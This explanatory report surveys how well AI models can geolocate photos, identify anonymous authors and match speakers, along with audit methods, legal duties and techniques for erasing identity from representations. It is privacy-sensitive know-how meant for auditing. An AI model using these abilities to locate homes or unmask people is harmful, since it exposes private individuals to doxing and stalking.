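In *Evaluating Precise Geolocation Inference Capabilities of Vision Language Models*, Jay, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tested how precisely 16 models could locate 1,602 Google Street View images from 88 countries. Each image came from a random point within 10 km of a city and faced a random direction. Four models had median errors below 300 km: OpenAI's o1 (183 km) and GPT-4o (216 km), and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro (287 km) and Gemini 1.5 Flash (299 km). Eight volunteers with little or no experience of GeoGuessr had a median error of 3,737 km. The models' rare failures were large, which raised o1's mean error to 681 km.

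The researchers then let some models use tools on a subset of 319 images. When a model could turn the camera and revise its guess, the mean error fell by 30.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 28.1% for GPT-4o over five guesses. With Google Lens, which searches the web for similar pictures, GPT-4o's median error rose from 197 to 368 km, and its share of guesses in the right country fell from 80% to 4%. A share that low is hard to reconcile with half of the guesses still being within 368 km, so a fault in recording the country names may explain part of the drop.

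Grainge and colleagues tested 25 models on four collections. The table shows three of these: photos chosen to resemble social media posts, Im2GPS3k, and 500 street views from around the world. The last column uses a much looser threshold.

| Model | Social-media-like photos, within 1 km | Im2GPS3k, within 1 km | Street views, within 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61% | 19.1% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60% | 12.5% | 4.0% |
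| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50% | 14.8% | 9.6% |
| o3 | 37% | 11.8% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36% | 6.9% | 2.0% |

About 85% of the social-media-like photos contain text, such as a shop sign, which probably explains much of the gap. The collection has 1,000 photos, but every score on it is a whole percentage, which suggests the researchers used only about 100. If so, the difference between 61% and 60% is too small to be meaningful. OpenAI's o3 gave no usable answer for a third of the images on average, yet it had the highest city accuracy. A tester should therefore report how often each model answers.

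Luo, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Doxing via the Lens*, used photos more like those that people share from their own lives. They took 500 photos with iPhones in six parts of California, including selfies and pictures of private homes and of reflections in cars and windows. They compared the models with 268 people who could search the web but had little experience of the task. The third column uses a threshold from California's privacy law, which treats location data as "precise" if it places someone within 1,850 feet (564 m).

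| | Gave a usable answer | Median error | Within 564 m, out of all photos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.5% | 4.6 km | 19.7% |
| GPT-5 | 78.4% | 4.4 km | 17.4% |
| o3 | 80.8% | 5.5 km | 14.7% |
| GPT-4o | 13.0% | 0.4 km | 6.0% |
| Non-expert people | 99.1% | 37.2 km | 6.0% |

With three guesses per photo, o3 reached 20.1%. GPT-4o has by far the lowest median error because the median covers only the few photos it answered, which were probably the easiest. When the researchers told it to work through the visual clues first, it answered 74% of the photos it had left unanswered and placed 12% of them within 564 m, so its low answer rate had hidden part of its ability.

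### Why the image source matters

The same model can be very accurate on one collection of photos and poor on another. *From Pixels to Places* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measured a median error of 4.2 km for Gemini 2.5 Pro on 6,152 street images, but 150 km on 2,929 photos that Google Maps users had taken at places in the United States. Many of these photos show interiors. Li, Yu and colleagues had removed street images without clear geographic clues, whereas Jay and colleagues kept images regardless of what the camera faced. This filtering may explain much of the difference between the two studies' medians.

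Results for newer models vary in the same way. GPT-5.2 placed 37.8% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 25 km, but only 18.0% of those in another collection, EarthWhere. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash placed 18.5% of the Im2GPS3k photos within 10 km but only 29.2% within 2,000 km. These figures look suspicious, because a model that finds the right town that often should usually find the right continent. It probably failed to give a usable answer for many photos.

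### Models released in 2026

Anthropic's test is the largest of these for recent models. It used 6,000 geotagged Flickr photos, balanced by continent and excluding pictures that nobody could locate, such as extreme close-ups. The models had no metadata and no search or other tools.

| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% |
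| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos. The top 0.01% of GeoGuessr players have a median error of 151 km, but they work from Street View scenes, where they can look around. Anthropic did not test people on its own photos, so the comparison is rough.

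Postma and Ramalho independently tested models on 52 photos that had never been online, some of them deliberately difficult. Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and Google's Gemini 4 Argon did best. Several models placed at least 10 of the photos within 1 km, and the best of them placed more than half within 25 km. Ten out of 52 is 19%, close to Anthropic's figures, but with so few photos the true rate could be from about 11% to 32%. No model came close to finding the exact spot every time.

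### From a road marking to a street

*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 explanations from three expert GeoGuessr players, including the 2025 world champion. The players usually started with clues to a broad region and then narrowed it down. The table works through an invented photo of a country road with a few houses. The first two clues come from a player's explanation of a Norwegian scene.

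| Clue in the photo | Stored knowledge | What the model can infer |
|---|---|---|
| Tall poles along the road | Nordic countries use such poles to mark roads in snow | Probably a Nordic country |
| Long dashes at the road's edge | Norway paints long dashes, Sweden short ones | Norway |
| Birch trees and painted wooden houses | Both are common in much of Norway | Fits, but hardly narrows the search |
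| A sign with a school's name | Two towns have a school with that name | One of two towns |
| A fjord behind the houses | Only one of the towns is on a fjord | One town |
| A bend in the road beside the school | The layout of the town's streets | One street |

Every step needs some stored knowledge. Reasoning combines the facts, keeps several candidates open and rules out those that don't fit. The last step needs knowledge so detailed that a model may lack it, but a map could supply it. One of the players took this step for a scene in Argentina, using the angles of a ridge and a road to suggest a particular provincial road.

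A model can misidentify a place when it lacks a relevant fact. In an example from Anthropic, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 answered Melbourne and Wellington because a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand misled them. More reasoning might not have helped them, because they were comparing the wrong candidates.

Reasoning can also fail when the facts are nearly right. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw a roadside post with an orange reflector and took it as proof that the photo was from Germany, but it was from Czechia. If such posts stood on 90% of German roads and 60% of Czech ones, seeing one would multiply the odds of Germany over Czechia by only 1.5, so the model should still have considered both countries. Early mistakes also spread to later steps. Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI models are bad at verifying photos* describes how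 xAI's Grok identified a photo of a flood in Spain as Venice, after other clues had suggested a European country.

A model's explanation is a poor guide to how it found a place. Talreja and colleagues scored how well each model's clues agreed with experts' clues, from 0 to 100. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44, while agreement among the experts scored 57. A language model given the answer but not the photo scored 18, and several small open models did little better. Some models also cited Google Maps, although they had no access to it.

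Many of the experts' clues were tiny, such as distant poles or faint lines. When the researchers shrank one image to 256 by 256 pixels, the open model Gemma 3 changed its guess from Vermont to the English Cotswolds. Testers should therefore submit photos at full resolution and check that the service does not shrink them.

### Controls

Testers should strip GPS tags and other metadata, and should leave out captions unless they want to measure their effect. In *AI Knows Where You Are*, Wang, Shao and Kim (2025) tested ten models on 1,080 Street View images from South Korea. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 15.9% within 1 km of the correct location from the image alone, and 56.5% when a caption mentioned the place or somewhere nearby.

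Landmarks need a separate score, because a model that recognises the Eiffel Tower may be unable to locate an ordinary street. In the Korean test, landmarks and tourist sites were the easiest to place within 1 km, while residential areas and natural scenes were the hardest. Human annotators should label the landmarks, because models apply the term inconsistently. In the study by Li, Yu and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Haiku reported a landmark in 99.7% of images, while the other models did so in 41.8%.

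Using photos that have never been online prevents a model from recalling the picture along with its caption. Anthropic repeated its test on photos from after the models' knowledge cutoff and got similar results. Neither control removes knowledge of the place itself, because a new photo may show a building that appears in thousands of old ones. Auditors usually want to measure that knowledge. Private photos become less reliable for this once researchers publish them, as Luo and colleagues did, because later models may train on them.

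Expert players recognise countries in Street View images partly from the camera quality and the car that carries the camera. A model could learn the same clues, which would not help it locate a photo taken with a phone.

As with texts, testers should run the same photos with and without search, because its effect is hard to predict. Google Lens made GPT-4o's guesses worse in the Street View test, but GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* reports that Lens on its own beat most of the language models in Bellingcat's tests in June 2025. Prompts also affect accuracy. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Mission*, found that general models had low accuracy, but reached 28.7% within 1 km using a method that guides a model through the clues step by step.

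### Regional differences

Li, Yu and colleagues found that all ten of their models were good at naming the country in images from the United States, Australia and Western Europe, but accuracy varied much more elsewhere. They suggest that the models had seen more training data from these regions. A worldwide average can therefore understate the risk to people in well-photographed countries and overstate it for others.

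The Korean benchmark shows that such differences also exist within a country. Wang and colleagues chose equal numbers of images from Seoul, the cities around it, other large cities, and smaller towns and counties. Averaged over the ten models, 37.4% of guesses for urban scenes fell within 20 km of the true location, compared with 13.6% for rural scenes. Scenes with foreign text were easier to locate (42.0%) than those with Korean text (34.4%), though foreign signs may be more common in places that are easy to recognise.

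Many of the wrong guesses were Seoul. To measure how concentrated each model's guesses were, the researchers calculated their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of guesses that name a given city. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 5.06 bits, equivalent to spreading its guesses evenly over about 33 cities. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 1.91 bits, equivalent to fewer than four cities.

Always guessing the biggest city can produce a respectable score. A quarter of the Korean images came from Seoul, and some surrounding cities also lie within 20 km of its centre, so a program that always answered with the centre of Seoul would be within 20 km for at least 25% of the images. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 28.8%, which may be no better than always guessing Seoul, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 42.2%. Testers should report the score from always guessing the most common city for any collection in which one city is common.

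### When the place is a home

Locating a home can help someone find the person who lives there, and a more precise location leaves fewer residents to check. In a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre, about 9,400 people live within 1 km of a given point, and about 94 live within 100 m. Someone who also knows the resident's first name or has a picture of the front door may then need only a short search. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* lists identification, tracking and gendered threats among the risks of locating photos with AI.

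Homes are harder to locate than many public places. Across the models that Luo and colleagues tested, the average share of guesses within 564 m was about 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes without people than for photos of people in public places. In the Korean test, the best model placed only 3.5% of all images within 100 m of their true location. Finding a specific house from one ordinary photo is therefore unusual in these tests, but they used models from 2025, and several photos of the same street would give an attacker more information.

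A home identifies a person less reliably than a face or voice does. A family may share the home, and a photo taken there may show a guest. The model supplies only the address, so finding a name requires another source, such as a property register or a neighbour. Moving house also breaks the link for future photos, while people can't easily replace their face or voice.

Being little known protects people less against recognition of places than against recognition of faces or writing. A model can rarely name a private person from their face or writing, because it has seldom seen their name beside either. But it may have learned from maps, property listings or other people's photos what that person's street looks like. The risk then depends on how well documented the street is, so a resident who has never posted anything can still be exposed.

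Models can also infer where people live from their writing. Anthropic gave models a week of public posts by each of 1,697 Twitter users from 2010, with usernames replaced by codes, and let them search the web. It counted the place where each person posted most as their home, though for some this may have been a workplace or campus. The median error was 20 km for Mythos Preview and 31 km for Sonnet 5, compared with 727 km for always guessing New York City. For 135 users (8%), at least one of six models reliably guessed within 1 km. Of these users, 95 had mentioned something specific, such as a dormitory, venue or street, and 17 had revealed their location through clues such as dialect, slang, local events and sports teams. Anthropic considers the other 23 mostly lucky guesses. To check for memorisation, it also gave the models only the codes of 185 users, and no model did better than always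 guessing New York.

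## Why ordinary evaluations miss these abilities

Developers usually test a model on the tasks they built it for, so they can miss even a strong ability outside those tasks. For example, Nguyen and colleagues trained an object-search model on images without people. On the YouTube-VIS test videos, the CLIP-based version scored 89.9% when searching for objects other than people and 86.8% when searching for people. On the OVIS videos, it scored 63.5% on other objects and 66.9% on people. A developer who ran only the object searches would have had no reason to suspect that the model could also find people. Testing this would have required no new footage, because the same videos contain both.

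### What system cards report

Developers of chat models publish system cards or model cards, which describe the tests they ran before release. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) covers a model that accepts text, images, audio and video. The card gives results on 18 benchmarks for skills such as coding, reading charts and understanding long videos. The automated safety tests it lists check replies to text and images but not audio, and its tests for severe risks cover weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research. It lists no test of identifying people, voices, authors or places.

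Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is over 200 pages long and has headings for child safety, mental health, political bias and the model's own welfare, but none for identifying people, voices, authors or places. Some of its tests of harmful requests may involve privacy, but they measure how the model handles a request, not what it could do if it complied.

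The image tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) have the same limitation. They combine pictures with requests that OpenAI's rules forbid, and the score is the share of safe replies. If such a request asked for a stranger's name, a model that gave no name would pass, whether or not it could identify the person.

Developers can run identification tests when they see a reason to. Anthropic measured how precisely its models locate photographs, but in a separate study of military targeting. The systematic evidence on authorship came from outside researchers. About three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, Desai and colleagues showed how many anonymous reviewers it could name.

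An auditor should first check the model's latest card. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* refers to one for Fable 5.2. If the card has no identification test, the auditor can ask what each kind of input the model takes could reveal about a person or place, then run a matching test and a naming test for each kind.

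### Poor answers from audio chat models

Even when a tester asks the right question, a model's answers may understate its ability. When Li and colleagues asked three audio chat models to compare speakers, the best, Qwen2.5-Omni, had an equal error rate (EER) of 32.03% on the standard VoxCeleb1-O list.

They then adapted this model with LoRA, using 200,000 labelled pairs of clips from a separate collection, VoxCeleb2. This trained about 14 million added parameters, in a model with about 7 billion. In a two-stage version, they first trained the audio encoder (the part that turns sound into representations) to distinguish 5,994 speakers, then trained the language model to compare clips. The table shows the error rates.

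| Test pairs | No adaptation | Trained on pairs | Two stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| VoxCeleb1-O | 32.03% | 7.01% | 4.37% |
| VoxCeleb1-H (same sex and nationality) | 44.70% | 19.31% | 9.43% |
| CN-Celeb | 31.93% | 16.49% | 16.74% |

*Can Audio Large Language Models Verify Speaker Identity?* (Ren, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains after training another model, Kimi-Audio, on labelled pairs. Its accuracy rose from 68.4% to 97.0% on pairs where the language spoken was a misleading clue, and from 53.7% to 80.9% on clips shorter than two seconds, slightly above ECAPA-TDNN's 78.8%.

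Accuracy also depends on how the tester presents the clips and asks the question. In one of Ren and colleagues' tests, the speakers in each pair were always of the same gender. The untrained Kimi-Audio was right for 64.0% of pairs when it received two separate clips and had to say whether the speaker was the same. It was right for 70.2% when the researchers joined the clips with a second of silence and asked how many people were speaking. When they overlaid the clips, accuracy fell to 50.0%.

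When Li and colleagues asked Kimi-Audio a yes-or-no question, its equal error rate (EER) was 62.26%. This is worse than chance, so its scores tended to favor the wrong answer, and reversing them would have given an EER of about 38%. Testers should therefore try several wordings and investigate any result much worse than chance.

Some audio chat models struggle even with simple properties of a voice. In *SpeakerCard-1M*, Peng, Plchot and colleagues (2026) gave eight of these models a recording and two written descriptions of the speaker that differed only in pitch level. The models chose the right description 49% to 77% of the time (guessing would give 50%). A network trained on such descriptions scored 88.66%. Pitch is easy to read from many speech models' representations, so the chat models may have the information and fail to use it. They may also lack clear boundaries between pitch levels,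 which the trained network had a chance to learn.

### Whether adaptation reveals an ability or teaches it

The drop to 7.01% may reflect an ability that Qwen2.5-Omni learned during the adaptation rather than one it already had. The adaptation used labels showing which clips had the same speaker, the same labels a developer would use to teach speaker recognition from scratch. In both of Li and colleagues' versions, the training also changed the audio encoder's output, so the encoder may have gained information about voices.

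The smaller improvement on CN-Celeb is consistent with two explanations. The training may have taught the model features specific to VoxCeleb, or the encoder may have already represented voices well, with the language model learning only to use that information for recordings like VoxCeleb's.

Testing the original encoder would settle the question. The tester would freeze the encoder and take the representations it passes to the language model. They would then train a small network on labelled pairs from a few hundred people and use it to compare clips from other people. Repeating the procedure with an untrained copy of the encoder would provide a baseline.

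If the original encoder gave an EER near 7% and the untrained copy gave a much higher one, the encoder already contained the information before the adaptation, but the prompted answers didn't show it. If the original encoder did little better than the untrained copy, most of the ability probably came from the adaptation. The tester could also adapt only the language model, leaving the encoder unchanged, to rule out that the small network was too weak.

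For images, an existing comparison requires no training on faces. LLaVA-1.5-7B did no better than guessing when asked to compare faces, although the representations from its image component matched faces well, as described earlier. Its answers clearly did not reflect information that those representations contained.

Whether adaptation reveals an existing ability or teaches a new one matters less to someone deciding whether to release a model's weights. Speaker labels for thousands of people are public, so outsiders could repeat the adaptation in either case. But they would gain little, because networks built for speaker recognition, such as ECAPA-TDNN, are more accurate and also freely available.

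### Low reasoning effort

Many chat models let the user choose how much they reason before answering. Desai and colleagues tested how this setting affects author identification, using 442 comments from 216 Reddit accounts, grouped by each model's self-reported familiarity with the username. The table shows how often Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account at each setting.

| Familiarity with the account | Low | Medium | High | Maximum |
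|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| A little familiar | 8.0% | 6.7% | 18.0% | 38.2% |
| Moderately familiar | 69.7% | 71.9% | 71.1% | 84.9% |
| Very familiar | 88.1% | 89.5% | 90.1% | 89.0% |

More reasoning made no difference for the accounts the model knew best, but it greatly increased the risk to those it knew slightly. A quick test at low reasoning effort would find the first group and miss most of the second. Desai and colleagues compare this to factual questions, where reasoning helps models recall rare facts more than common ones.

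The exact size of the increase is uncertain. Only 19 slightly familiar accounts had valid answers at both the lowest and highest settings, and accuracy on those rose from 8.4% to 44.2%. The researchers ran this comparison through Claude Code, where Fable 5.2 refuses more often, and they left refusals out of the accuracy figures. The percentages in a table row may therefore be based on somewhat different comments. But accuracy on slightly familiar accounts also rose for two other models, from 11.2% to 33.6% for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 27.6% with no reasoning to 40.0% at high effort for Gemini 4 Argon.

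Most of Fable 5.2's increase came when effort rose from high to maximum. Its main results on Reddit, including the 31% average, used high effort, so they probably understate what it can do. Testers who cannot run everything at maximum effort can use it on a sample of slightly familiar people, where it should matter most. If accuracy is still rising at the highest setting, they should report the result as a minimum.

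### Averages and the choice of people

That 31% average is a poor estimate of almost any user's risk, because accuracy ranged from 2% to 69% depending on how much the user had posted. The gap was even wider when the researchers grouped users by how familiar they were to the model. Fable 5.2 was right in all five runs for 92.7% of comments by the 39 most familiar users, but for only 0.4% of comments by unfamiliar users.

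Suppose a tester gives a model one text from each of 1,000 people. The model names 90% of the 50 best-known people and 1% of the other 950, so it gets 45 + 9.5 = 54.5 right on average. A report that the model identifies about 5% of people would make the problem look minor, even though the model can name most of the 50 best-known people.

Models score near zero when tested on naming complete strangers and high when tested on naming celebrities. Neither test measures the risk to people in between, such as a local journalist or a regular on a technical forum.

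Testers can use familiarity ratings to decide in advance which people to look at more closely. In Desai and colleagues' study, writers with an average rating of at least 1.5 out of 3 accounted for 45% of the texts but about 90% of Opus 5.5's correct answers. Counting posts is a weaker substitute. Among Reddit accounts with similar activity, Opus 5.5 identified between 17% and 56% of those it rated as familiar and at most 14% of the others. Testers should report results for each familiarity group and the number of people in it.

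An overall accuracy score can also mislead when it combines different types of text. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 56% of the six researchers' own reviews. It was right on 68% of the ordinary reviews but 31% of the meta-reviews, which are much shorter and came from only two people.

### Refusals that look like failures

A test that counts refusals as wrong answers makes a model seem less capable than it is. Fable 5.2 gave no answer to about a quarter of the Reddit comments through Claude Code, but to only about 1% through the programming interface. If the refused comments were no harder than the rest, counting the missing Claude Code answers as wrong would lower an accuracy of 31% to 23%.

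Leaving out refusals can also distort the result. If a model tends to refuse when it recognises someone, the remaining samples will be the hardest ones. It is safer to report right names, wrong names, "don't know" answers and refusals separately. The tester can then retry the refused samples with more neutral wording or through another service.

Developers can separate ability from willingness more directly by running identification tests on a version of the model without safeguards. Anthropic's system card describes such a "helpful-only" version and notes that outside evaluators may test versions with or without harmlessness training.

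### Legal duties that depend on a declared purpose

Laws can leave the same gap if they impose duties based on a product's purpose. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places its strictest requirements on high-risk systems. Whether software counts as high-risk often depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider describes in instructions, sales material and technical documents. One high-risk use is remote biometric identification, or identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database.

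A company that sells a tool for finding cars and bags in video does not declare finding people as a purpose, so it may have no duty under the EU AI Act's biometric rules to check whether the tool can also do that. A customer who changes the tool's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties, but may not know the tool has this ability. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them for systemic risks, but the Act does not specifically require providers to test whether the models can identify people.

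Data protection law depends less on what the developer intended. Nguyen and colleagues explain that, under the European Data Protection Board's Opinion 28/2024 on AI models, a model is not anonymous if someone can obtain personal data from it, even if nobody designed it to provide such data. The Board, which brings together national regulators, asks whether the likelihood of obtaining personal data about people in the training data is insignificant. A language model that can identify from memory who wrote unsigned texts would probably fail this test.

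The object-search network trained from scratch without people has no personal data from training to reveal, but Nguyen and colleagues argue that whoever runs such a model on footage of people still has data protection duties. A police force may therefore have a duty to protect the people in its footage when only the developer is well placed to discover what the model can do.

### Whether matching by clothing is biometric

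Biometric data gets stronger protection than most personal data. The EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which covers police use, defines it as personal data with three features:

- it results from specific technical processing
- it relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics
- it allows or confirms the unique identification of that person

Nguyen and colleagues think that re-identification by clothing and similar cues is unlikely to meet this definition. Clothes are neither stable nor unique, and surveillance images are often too coarse to show a face clearly. They also warn that under a broader reading, any AI search for a person's image would count as biometric identification, which would make it harder to distinguish biometric data from other personal data.

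There are good arguments on the other side, some of which they raise themselves. An object-search model, like a biometric system, turns a photograph into a template and compares it with others. It is often unclear whether a match came from a coat or from the wearer's build, which is a physical characteristic. The Board's 2020 guidelines on video devices treat detecting that someone has re-entered an area as unique identification when the system uses stored biometric templates. The guidelines do not settle whether a combination of weak cues, such as build, hair and clothing, can count as biometric.

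The AI Act's definition of biometric data may also be broader. Nguyen and colleagues cite the 2021 proposal, which counted data as biometric only if they allowed or confirmed a person's unique identification. The adopted Act dropped that condition, although according to its introductory text, the term should be interpreted in light of existing data protection law.

The narrow view is convincing when a search uses only a coat, but less convincing when it uses the whole figure. An auditor can gather useful evidence by testing the model on the same people in different clothes. If the model still matches them, it must be using something more lasting than their outfits, and the main argument for the narrow view no longer applies. Nguyen and colleagues also want checks before and after a product's release to include tests for unintended identification, which would help evaluations catch these abilities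 whichever view prevails.

### A short audit checklist

1. List every kind of input the model accepts, and write a matching claim and a naming claim to test for each.
2. Read the latest system card, and separate tests of what the model can do from tests of what it agrees to do.
3. If the weights or representations are available, try cosine matching first and then a probe, using new people and an untrained network for comparison.
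4. Try several prompts, and record answer probabilities where the service provides them.
5. Run at least a sample at maximum reasoning effort, both with and without search.
6. Include people with different levels of exposure, and report each group separately.
7. Count refusals separately from wrong answers, and retry them another way.
8. Compare the results with the product's declared purpose, and get legal advice if the model can identify people in ways that purpose does not mention.

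## Removing identity from a model's representations

A developer who finds an unwanted identification ability can try to remove it by taking the identifying information out of the model or its representations. The developer can instead suppress the ability, leaving the information in place but blocking its use. Removal, if it works, also protects people when outsiders obtain the representations. Developers can attempt removal before, during or after training.

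The simplest idea is to leave people out of the training data. Nguyen and colleagues found that this fails for bodies, because an object-search network trained on images without people could still match people. It isn't an option for voices and texts, because every recording of speech has a speaker and nearly every text has a human writer. A developer can leave out particular people, which should stop the model from naming them but not from matching one sample of theirs to another.

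### Training against an adversary

Adversarial censoring trains a model to do its task while hiding a chosen attribute, such as identity. It uses three networks. An encoder E turns the input x into a representation, a classifier C predicts the task's label y from it, and an adversary D tries to predict the sensitive attribute s from it. Song and Shmatikov give the objective as:

min over E and C, max over D, of the average of γ log p(s | E(x)) − log p(y | E(x))

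D raises the first term by predicting s more accurately. E lowers that term by changing the representation so that D predicts s less accurately. E and C together lower the rest by predicting y well. The constant γ sets how much hiding s matters compared with predicting y.

Song and Shmatikov also tested a method without an adversary. It maximises I(z, y) − βI(z, x) − λI(z, s), where z is the representation and I is mutual information, the number of bits one quantity reveals about another. The aim is a representation that reveals a lot about the label y, little about the input x in general and nothing about s. The method has to approximate these terms because computing them exactly is infeasible in practice.

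They then attacked the censored representations in two ways. In the basic attack, the attacker trains a new network to predict the attribute from the censored representation z. In the de-censoring attack, the attacker first trains a separate model to recognise the attribute and takes its representation z′ of each example. The attacker then trains a small network T to minimise ‖T(z) − z′‖², so that T(z) approximates an uncensored representation, and predicts the attribute from T(z).

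The table covers four of the tasks described earlier: predicting gender from faces, indoor or outdoor setting from scenes, age from tweets, and score from reviews. The attribute is the type of scene in the scene task and the person's identity in the other three.

| Data | Censoring | Main task | Attribute, basic attack | Attribute, de-censored | Guessing the attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | None | 98.77% | 33.65% | – | 1.42% |
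| Faces | Adversarial | 97.90% | 30.23% | 40.37% | 1.42% |
| Faces | Mutual information | 97.66% | 10.61% | 16.40% | 1.42% |
| Scenes | None | 91.41% | 31.03% | – | 1.37% |
| Scenes | Adversarial | 90.84% | 12.56% | 19.71% | 1.37% |
| Scenes | Mutual information | 89.82% | 2.29% | 3.10% | 1.37% |
| Tweets | None | 76.22% | 38.46% | – | 6.93% |
| Tweets | Adversarial | 57.97% | 34.27% | 36.55% | 6.93% |
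| Reviews | None | 57.81% | 33.09% | – | 15.88% |
| Reviews | Adversarial | 56.79% | 27.32% | 31.36% | 15.88% |

Adversarial censoring barely protected the people in the face images. On tweets, it lowered the model's performance on its main task by 18 points but reduced the accuracy of identifying the writer by only 4. De-censoring then raised identification accuracy on faces to 40.37%, higher than for the uncensored model. Most likely, de-censoring is a stronger attack, and the basic attack had missed some of the identity information in the original representation. A fair comparison would use the same attack before and after censoring.

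On faces and tweets, raising γ hurt performance on the main task and had little or no effect on the attack. On reviews, the attack became more accurate.

Adversarial censoring had looked more effective in earlier tests, but they used logistic regression as the attacker, which is weaker than the adversary used in training. The encoder learns to defeat one adversary, and a new network trained on the finished representations can find identity information that adversary missed.

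Censoring one layer also leaves the others open to attack. After Song and Shmatikov censored the last layer of the face model, they built an identity classifier on an earlier layer. It was up to 7.4 points more accurate than one trained from scratch on the same small set of labelled faces. Censoring the first layer mostly prevented this, but at the highest strength it lowered the gender classifier's accuracy by 45 points, to no better than guessing.

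Both methods need a list of attributes to hide and training examples labelled with them. Panwar and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving the adversary random labels to stand in for attributes the developer has not thought of. The encoder learns to do its own task while making the random labels harder to predict. On generated images of shapes, this improved their "trust score", which is lower when a classifier can predict other properties from the features. The method might not remove identity, however, because random labels have nothing to do with who is in a picture. A model could make them unpredictable and still give similar representations to pictures of the same person.

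### Making voices interchangeable

ContentVec, a version of HuBERT, reduces speaker information without using speaker labels in its own training. Qian and colleagues first change the prediction targets. They use voice-conversion software to turn every training recording into the same person's voice before computing the clusters, so the cluster numbers depend less on who was speaking.

The program also makes two altered copies of each recording. In each copy, it multiplies the pitch and the vocal tract resonances by separate random factors between about 0.7 and 1.4, and changes the balance of frequencies. This alters the voice but largely preserves the words, because speech sounds depend on the ratios between resonances. A contrastive loss then trains the model to represent the same moment similarly in both copies and different moments differently. The third measure is to feed the separate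 voice description mentioned earlier into the last stage of prediction.

Qian and colleagues report that ContentVec consistently did better than standard models on tasks that depend on what people say, so reducing speaker information seems to have helped with those tasks.

The protection should be strongest at the model's output. The contrastive loss acts on the sixth layer from the end, so earlier layers may still contain much information about the voice, and anyone with the weights can read those layers. The two altered copies also share the speaker's rhythm, accent and habits of pronunciation, so the contrastive loss does not train the model to discard them.

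### Pushing images of people apart

For images, Nguyen and colleagues reversed the usual training for matching. Their confusion loss is:

(1/k) log(1 + Σ e^(k(s − m)))

The sum covers every pair of images of people in a batch whose representations have a cosine similarity s above a margin m, and k controls how much the loss focuses on the most similar pairs. The loss falls as the representations move apart, even if the images show the same person. The training program multiplies this loss by a weight and adds it to the ordinary loss for matching objects. The method needs images labelled as showing people, so a developer can't use it if they also leave people out of the data.

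They paired it with index exclusion, in which a detector looks for people in the footage and the system leaves their representations out of the searchable index. Strictly speaking, this is suppression, since the model can still compute those representations. The table shows mean average precision (mAP) for a CLIP-based model.

| Search | No safeguard | Index exclusion | Confusion loss | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
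| People, YouTube-VIS | 86.8% | 4.4% | 10.6% | 1.7% |
| Other objects, YouTube-VIS | 89.9% | 89.0% | 82.8% | 82.0% |
| People, OVIS | 66.9% | 0.8% | 7.7% | 0.1% |
| Other objects, OVIS | 63.5% | 63.0% | 51.9% | 51.5% |
| People, Market-1501 | 23.5% | 3.7% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

With both safeguards, the score for people on YouTube-VIS fell from 86.8% to 1.7%, while the score for other objects fell by about 8 points. On OVIS, the score for other objects fell by 12 points. Index exclusion alone achieved most of the protection with almost no loss, but it fails for anyone the detector mistakes for an object. Nguyen and colleagues warn that this may happen more often to some groups of people than to others. Searching with an image of only part of a person also weakens the protection.

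The study measured only retrieval by cosine similarity and did not train a probe on the new representations. It therefore doesn't show that the confusion loss removed identity. The representations of two images of the same person may be far apart overall and still agree in a few directions, which a trained probe could find.

### Erasing directions after training

A developer can also edit a model's representations without changing the model itself. If speaker information lies along certain directions, deleting those directions should remove it. In the older speech models described earlier, deleting them ruined a linear probe's ability to identify speakers but barely affected its ability to identify speech sounds.

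Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced a more exact version, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), in *LEACE* (2023). It rests on a proof that, for any convex loss, linear classifiers can achieve no lower loss than a constant guess if, and only if, every class has the same average representation. The losses testers normally use are convex. Equal averages are sufficient because replacing every clip's representation with its speaker's average cannot raise a linear classifier's average loss. If all speakers have the same average, the classifier then receives the same input for everyone, so it can do no better than a constant guess.

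LEACE makes the averages equal with the formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a representation and μ is the average representation. W rescales the data to vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions that correlate with the labels, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result changes the representations as little as possible, measured by the average squared change. Belrose and colleagues used this to erase gender from the representations of short biographies in BERT, an early language model. Linear classifiers could then predict gender no better than by guessing, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%.

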